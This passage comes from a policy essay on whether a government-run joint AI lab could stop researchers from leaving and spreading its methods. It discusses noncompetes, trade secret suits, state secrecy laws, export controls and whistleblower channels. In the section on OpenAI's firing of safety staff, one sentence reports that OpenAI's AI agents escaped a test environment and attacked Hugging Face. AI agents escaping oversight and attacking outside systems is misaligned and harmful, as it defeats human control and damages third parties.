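However, some useful research needs little computing power. Recursive Superintelligence, a new lab devoted to AI that improves AI, built a system that proposes experiments, runs them and keeps whatever works. According to Kahn, the system made a set of 235 basic calculations on AI chips run 18 per cent faster, working with small models and a small fixed budget. A group doing this kind of work could find ways around a cap on computing power while staying below it. If better methods kept halving the computing power required every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023, then after two years outsiders could use the permitted amount to do what had once taken eight times as much. They would progress more slowly if the joint lab kept its methods secret, but researchers leaving the lab would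 know those methods.

A ban would also cut off most private money, since investors would have little reason to fund a company that could not legally train or sell its product. Alphabet and several venture capital firms probably would not have backed Discovery Loop under such a ban. A government outside the agreement might still pay, because it could want a powerful system for its own use. The researcher who left would then be funded by one state, much like the colleagues still at the joint lab.

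Colleagues are harder to keep apart. According to Axios, the most sought-after researchers can recruit others, and one prominent departure can prompt more. Dean and Ghemawat, for example, began working together before either joined Google. A joint lab would bring together most of the field's best people, making it easier for them to find partners for a new venture. MAGIC's separate compartments would limit this, and someone who left alone would find few experienced people outside the lab to hire.

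The member governments could leave researchers no legal place to work within their territory. The United States showed how quickly a government can act against a frontier developer in June 2026, when it put export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic disabled both models for all users while the controls lasted. But those models were already finished and had a known owner. A small group that had not yet trained a model would be harder to find, and noncompetes would have little effect on someone who had moved to a country whose courts did not enforce them.

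An AI researcher would need a country with a large data centre, whereas Cline needed only two hospitals willing to have him. Most countries buy their AI chips from a handful of companies in the United States and allied states, so a Western joint lab could stop many countries from hosting a rival by refusing to sell them chips. It would have much less power over China, which makes some of its own chips and already has strong labs.

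A researcher who left wanting only credit would need none of this. If they had found a much cheaper way to train models, they could publish it from home under their own name and let others supply the computing power. Any developer outside the ban could then use it.

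## Legal tools for keeping researchers in place

A joint lab in a democracy could not lawfully force its researchers to stay. American and British courts will not order people to keep working for an employer they want to leave. They will sometimes order a departing researcher not to work for competitors for some months, or to keep the old employer's secrets for much longer. Governments can also threaten prison for revealing official secrets. Former staff who obey all these restrictions would still know how to do research, so the law could delay the spread of a joint lab's methods but do much less to stop them from inventing new ones elsewhere.

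### Noncompetes and garden leave

An employer enforces a noncompete by asking a court for an injunction, an order that the employee can go to prison for ignoring. Courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, will not grant one. *Section 16600* of the California Business and Professions Code (2024) voids any contract that stops someone from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business", with a few exceptions. It covers noncompetes in employment "no matter how narrowly tailored". *Section 16600.5* of the same code applies this rule regardless of where or when the employee signed. An employer who tries to enforce such a contract breaks the law, and the employee can sue. Someone who signed a noncompete in London could take a job in San Francisco and ask a California court to ignore the noncompete, although a British court might still award damages against them.

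California's ban on noncompetes has an exception that lets people who sell a business promise the buyer that they won't compete with it. If governments formed a joint lab by buying the AI companies, they could probably use this exception to bind founders and other large shareholders. They could not use it to bind ordinary staff, because Californian courts have refused to enforce noncompetes when an employer sold employees shares as a pretext for imposing them. Congress could also override California's law for the lab's staff, since federal law takes precedence over state law.

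In May 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, issued a rule that would have banned nearly all new noncompetes from that September and cancelled most existing ones, except those of senior executives. A court in Texas struck it down in August, finding that the FTC had exceeded its powers. The FTC dropped its appeals in September 2025 and removed the rule from the federal code the following February, as it explains in *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026). In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), the FTC's chairman agreed that noncompetes can be "pernicious", but wanted to challenge the worst ones case by case and leave legislation to Congress and the states.

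A joint lab with sites in several places would therefore face very different laws.

| Place | Position on noncompetes | Longest term |
|---|---|---|
| California | Void in employment | None |
| Florida | Enforceable against highly paid staff, under a 2025 law | Four years |
| England | Enforceable if reasonable | No fixed limit, but rarely more than a year |
| Germany | Enforceable if the employer pays at least half the former salary | Two years |
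| China | Enforceable against senior and technical staff, with compensation | Two years |
| India | Void after employment ends | None |

A lab founded by treaty might avoid some of these differences. CERN, for example, sets its own staff rules, and its employees take disputes to an international tribunal instead of a Swiss or French labour court. But a treaty lab would still need a national court to stop a former employee from starting a new job, so the treaty would have to require every member state to enforce the lab's noncompetes.

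In England an employer has to show that a noncompete protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and lasts no longer than necessary. Garden leave is easier to defend because the employee stays on the payroll and owes the employer loyalty until the leave ends. ITC.ua reports that four former Google DeepMind employees told Business Insider that some British staff could not work for competitors for six to twelve months after leaving, though Google still paid them. Such terms were common among people who worked on the Gemini models. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* quotes one former employee asking, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" Google said it used such terms selectively and in line with market standards.

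If a researcher had to wait a year before joining a competitor, what they remembered would lose much of its value. If methods keep improving as fast as they did between 2012 and 2023, the rest of the field will need only about 35 per cent as much computing power to get the same results after a year. A method that put the lab ahead when the researcher left might by then be of little use to a competitor. The researcher's judgment about which experiments to try would stay useful for much longer.

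A government could also afford garden leave. If a tenth of the staff in the European plan for a CERN for AI left each year, paying them to stay at home for twelve months would add about €150 million to a wage bill of €1.5 billion.

It is less clear that such terms persuade people to stay. OpenAI hired 5.7 researchers and engineers for each one who left in 2025, and Anthropic hired 22, according to estimates in Fortune (2026). Neither could enforce a noncompete in California. DeepMind could use noncompetes in Britain, yet its ratio had fallen to about two by 2026. But growing companies have high ratios whatever the law, and nobody knows how many more people DeepMind would have lost without its contracts.

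British law may become less favourable to employers. In 2023 the Conservative government promised to limit noncompetes to three months, but it never passed the law. In November 2025 the Labour government published a working paper with options including a time limit, a complete ban and a ban only for people below a certain salary. It invited comments until February 2026. The 2023 plan would not have restricted garden leave. If a new law did the same, an AI lab could replace its noncompetes with longer notice periods.

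### How noncompetes affected inventors in Michigan

The best-known evidence on noncompetes comes from a mistake by Michigan's legislature. In 1985 it passed a general competition law that replaced several older statutes, including a 1905 statute that voided noncompetes. Lawmakers apparently did not notice that this change let employers enforce them. The mistake is useful to researchers because Michigan did not change its law in response to anything inventors were doing.

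In a 2009 study, Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming examined whether inventors changed employers less often after Michigan began enforcing noncompetes. They followed inventors through patents, which name the inventor and usually the employer, and counted a move when the same person patented for a different company. Inventors in Michigan became about 8 per cent less likely to move, relative to inventors over the same years in states that still did not enforce noncompetes. The fall was larger among those who worked in a narrow technical field or whose skills were most useful to their current employer.

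Many frontier AI researchers are specialists of this kind, so noncompetes might reduce their job moves more than the average inventor's. Even so, with an 8 per cent fall, a lab that would have lost 100 researchers in a year would still lose 92. The effect on inventors who had signed noncompetes was probably larger, because the average includes those who hadn't. If half the inventors had signed and the rest behaved as before, the fall among signers would be about 16 per cent.

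The method misses people who stopped patenting, including any who took a job outside their field to avoid a lawsuit. Michigan's car industry was also in upheaval at the time. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming allowed for this, but they may not have removed its influence completely. Hawaii later made the opposite change, banning noncompetes for technology workers in 2015. Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues found that these workers then changed jobs about 11 per cent more often, which gives some support to the Michigan result.

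Marx, Fleming and Jasjit Singh studied Michigan again in 2015 to see where inventors moved. After 1985, more of them left for states that did not enforce noncompetes, especially those with many collaborators and the most cited patents. A joint lab that covered only some countries could have the same problem. Its noncompetes would restrain researchers who wanted to stay near home, while the best researchers, who could find work anywhere, moved to a country outside the agreement.

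Noncompetes can also affect how much a whole field invents. Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei examined every change in American states' noncompete laws between 1991 and 2014. They reported in 2023 that an average-sized increase in enforceability reduced patenting by 16 to 19 per cent over the next ten years. Workers who change jobs take ideas with them, and employers who kept their workers do not seem to have done enough extra research to make up for the loss.

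Someone who wants AI to advance more slowly might welcome this effect. It would probably be weaker after a merger, because researchers inside a single lab could share ideas without changing employer. But noncompetes would still keep former staff away from universities and companies working on safety if the lab defined its competitors broadly. The lab could exempt safety research in its contracts, but it would then have to decide which research qualified.

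Employees may also obey noncompetes that no court would enforce. Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara found in 2020 that noncompetes were about as common in states that did not enforce them as in states that did, and that workers in both groups of states cited them as a reason for turning down jobs. Frontier AI researchers can afford better legal advice than most of these workers, and the companies trying to hire them would be willing to pay for it.

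### Trade secret suits

An employer without a noncompete can still sue over trade secrets. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. Courts can order a former employee to return files and stop using the secret, and can award damages. But the act does not allow an injunction that prevents someone from taking a job. A judge can attach conditions to the new job only with evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, not merely that the person knows one.

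Courts can put strict conditions on a researcher's new job. In 2025 a federal judge in California temporarily barred the engineer Xuechen Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI had accused him of copying its files before he accepted a job there. Some courts outside California restrict employees even when they have taken nothing. In 1995 an appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager out of his new job at Quaker for about five months, on the grounds that he could hardly have avoided using PepsiCo's plans. California courts reject that argument because it turns a duty of secrecy into a noncompete.

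Apple's case against OpenAI illustrates how such a suit works when hundreds of people have moved. Apple sued in July 2026 and named OpenAI's hardware chief, Tang Yew Tan, and a former iPhone engineer, Chang Liu. Law360's *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft* reports that Apple accused them of a coordinated scheme to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer devices. The claims rest on the Defend Trade Secrets Act and on intellectual property agreements the two men signed, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). Apple also says they taught new recruits how to avoid scrutiny when leaving Apple. It later accused at least 11 more former employees of keeping or using its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

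OpenAI denies this. It argues that Apple is trying to stop people from leaving and has presented ordinary job interviews as theft, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). In October, OpenAI alleged that an employee who had come from Apple and later returned there had sent more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts. Apple said it had found no evidence of this.

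At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to forbid OpenAI from using Apple's information, but he called Apple's request to inspect every device and repository that held its secrets a "huge ask". OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to have experts copy the contents of 14 employees' devices, as reported by Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still under orders to hand over more information about its recruitment and employees' devices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

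None of these measures would send the 400 or so former Apple employees back or stop them from designing devices for OpenAI. Apple's lawyer told the judge that only "a few bad apples" were at fault. The case is about hardware, where theft often leaves evidence such as drawings and supplier lists on a laptop. An AI researcher could explain a new training method to a colleague over lunch, and the former employer would struggle to prove the conversation happened. The case had lasted about three months by the October hearing, which can be most of the lead one AI company has over another.

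Criminal penalties are harsher. Stealing a trade secret can bring up to ten years in prison in the United States, or fifteen if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both offences. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI computing systems while involved with Chinese companies. Prosecutors had the files as evidence, as they do in most successful cases.

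### Confidentiality and shares at OpenAI

Employers can also rely on money and on the power to dismiss people. The prospect of losing $5 million in unvested shares could be a stronger reason to stay than a noncompete, but a competitor can offer $5 million of its own shares to make up for the loss. Employers also compete by letting shares vest sooner, and Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among elite researchers' perks. A joint lab owned by governments would probably have no shares to offer, though it could promise bonuses or pensions to people who stayed for several years.

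In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had gone further and required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and not to reveal the promise, or risk losing shares they had already earned. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign and expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Within days the company dropped the term and released most former employees from their promises.

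The threat probably kept some people quiet, even though OpenAI never carried it out. OpenAI dropped the threat after embarrassing publicity, at a time when it needed to recruit researchers who could easily work elsewhere. A joint lab with no lawful competitors would have less to fear from such publicity.

Ordinary confidentiality rules give employers considerable power over researchers, as OpenAI showed in October 2026 when it dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online library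 of AI models. Korbak was also the contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked for an independent audit.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their accounts in posts on X and in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing, that it had fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni had been discussing with other companies how to keep models' reasoning open to inspection, and said he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang said OpenAI objected to her opening an executive's email. By her account, she had access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes. All three denied leaking a story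 about a new model to The Information.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the July incident. On 9 October it repeated that a thorough investigation had found breaches of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because the evidence is confidential. Both the dismissed researchers and OpenAI have reason to defend their actions.

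The effect on other staff may depend little on who is right. Korbak and colleagues wrote that policies on the investigation were still "being developed in real time", and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If employees can't tell which conversations might get them fired, it is safest for them to talk less. Three weeks before his dismissal, Korbak had written on X that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

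Since January 2026, California law has barred large AI developers in the state from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person inside the company. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients, and it would be little help to someone dismissed for breaking a general rule about documents.

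### Secrets that belong to the state

A government lab could impose much stronger secrecy rules. Anyone who receives a security clearance in the United States signs a lifelong secrecy agreement. Revealing information about national defence can bring ten years in prison for each offence. The government can also end a career in secret work without a trial by withdrawing the clearance, as it did with Oppenheimer. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that judges generally cannot review the merits of such decisions.

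A security clearance doesn't stop anyone from resigning or working for a private company. But in 2022 Congress passed restrictions similar to a noncompete agreement for former American intelligence staff who held sensitive posts. They may not work for any foreign government for 30 months, and may never work for the governments of China, Russia and a few other countries. A joint lab could ask its members to pass similar laws for its researchers. Because these laws would forbid the job itself, they would limit where researchers could use their skills as well as help protect secrets.

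The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all information about the design and manufacture of atomic weapons and the production of their fuel, unless the government has released it. Most official secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Anyone who passes it on to harm the United States can be imprisoned for life.

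Applied to AI, such a law could cover a researcher who left a joint lab and worked out a cheaper training method at home. An ordinary secrecy agreement might not, because the researcher had the idea after leaving. Congress would have to write a new law, since the 1954 act covers only nuclear matters, and it would be difficult to define which discoveries the law covers. Few people outside government work on nuclear weapons design, but thousands of university researchers and companies work on training neural networks. A definition broad enough to include every useful discovery would make much of computer science secret.

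The Restricted Data rules might not survive a free speech challenge. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had never held a clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. About six months later a newspaper published a letter with similar information, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule on the law.

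People who have had access to secrets may also have to submit their writing for approval before publication, a requirement called prepublication review. In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government accepted for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still ruled against him, six to three, in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), because he had promised to let the agency review his writing first. He had to hand over everything the book had earned, about $140,000, and submit his future writing for approval.

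Prepublication review would work better against memoirs than against the disclosures a joint lab had most reason to fear. Losing the profits from publication would hardly trouble a researcher who wanted credit, because a paper on a new training method earns its author nothing directly and anyone can post it online for free. The researcher would keep credit for being first and pay the government nothing, unless the paper contained classified information and prosecutors brought charges.

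### Sharing with foreigners and travelling abroad

Export controls can apply to knowledge as well as goods. Under American rules, an engineer who explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California has in effect exported it to the colleague's country, and may need a licence first. The rules exempt colleagues with permanent residence. Deliberate violations can bring twenty years in prison. But export controls generally don't cover unclassified research once someone has published it, so people in China might be able to read about a method that a researcher could not lawfully have explained to a Chinese colleague before publication.

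The rules on AI models themselves have changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the government announced that companies would need licences to export the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models. It abandoned the plan in May, days before companies had to comply. In June 2026 it imposed the controls that led Anthropic to disable Fable and Mythos. A researcher could reasonably be unsure what the rules would be by the time they changed jobs.

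One set of controls has directly restricted how people use their skills. In October 2022 the United States began requiring its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if the work used no American technology. Within days, foreign suppliers such as the Dutch company ASML told their American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. A similar rule could forbid Americans to help train frontier models outside a joint lab. It would not bind French or Indian researchers who had learned the same things at the lab, unless France or India passed the same rule.

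China reportedly restricts some AI researchers' travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal secrets. The Information reported the next month that some employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had to hand in their passports. Chinese law allows the government to stop citizens from leaving if it thinks their departure could harm national security. The authorities publish no list of the people affected, so neither report shows how many there are or how long the restrictions last.

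Democracies have occasionally done something similar. In 1981 the US Supreme Court ruled that the State Department could revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's agents abroad. But a researcher who only wanted to work abroad would be a much harder case. International human rights law protects the right to leave any country and allows only restrictions necessary for reasons such as national security. A joint lab would have to argue that a researcher's general ability was a security risk, even if the researcher had promised to reveal nothing.

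The American government once acted on that argument, with poor results. Qian Xuesen was a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance over alleged communist ties. He decided to return to China, but officials stopped him and confined him to the Los Angeles area for about five years. When they let him go in 1955, his knowledge of American secrets was out of date, but he could still train engineers and organise a laboratory. He later led China's missile programme, which fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966.

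Qian might have stayed in America if the government had not accused him of disloyalty. His case suggests that rules meant to keep scientists in place can also give them a reason to leave, by treating them as a danger.

### Whom the rules would deter or silence

Most of these tools bind only people who have agreed to them or have already seen the secrets. Governments would probably discuss a joint lab in public for months before it opened, and researchers who disliked the planned terms could leave before then. A 25-year-old who joined might work there for only five years but be subject to prepublication review for perhaps fifty. The people most willing to sign might suit a secret lab because they cared little about publishing, or they might be poor candidates with few other offers.

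Secrecy rules would also fall unevenly on those who did join. An ambitious researcher can often continue frontier work elsewhere without revealing any documents, because skill matters most. But a researcher who wants to warn the public about a dangerous model usually has to reveal secrets to describe it. Under the same contract, a researcher could therefore face prison for giving that warning but be free to work elsewhere after a year of paid leave.

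A joint lab could reduce this difference by giving researchers a lawful channel for warnings. Since 1998, American intelligence staff have been able to report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, a watchdog inside the government, who passes it to the intelligence committees of Congress. The process keeps the information secret, but employees have complained that managers punish them anyway, often by taking away their security clearance.

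In a lab with several member governments, it would matter which government received the warning. A minister who had promised voters a breakthrough might prefer not to hear that the model was unsafe, while a minister from another member state might welcome a reason to stop a project that mainly benefited someone else. If researchers could report to all the members at once, one government could not suppress the warning as easily. But every government would then also learn about the model, and some might want to build their own.
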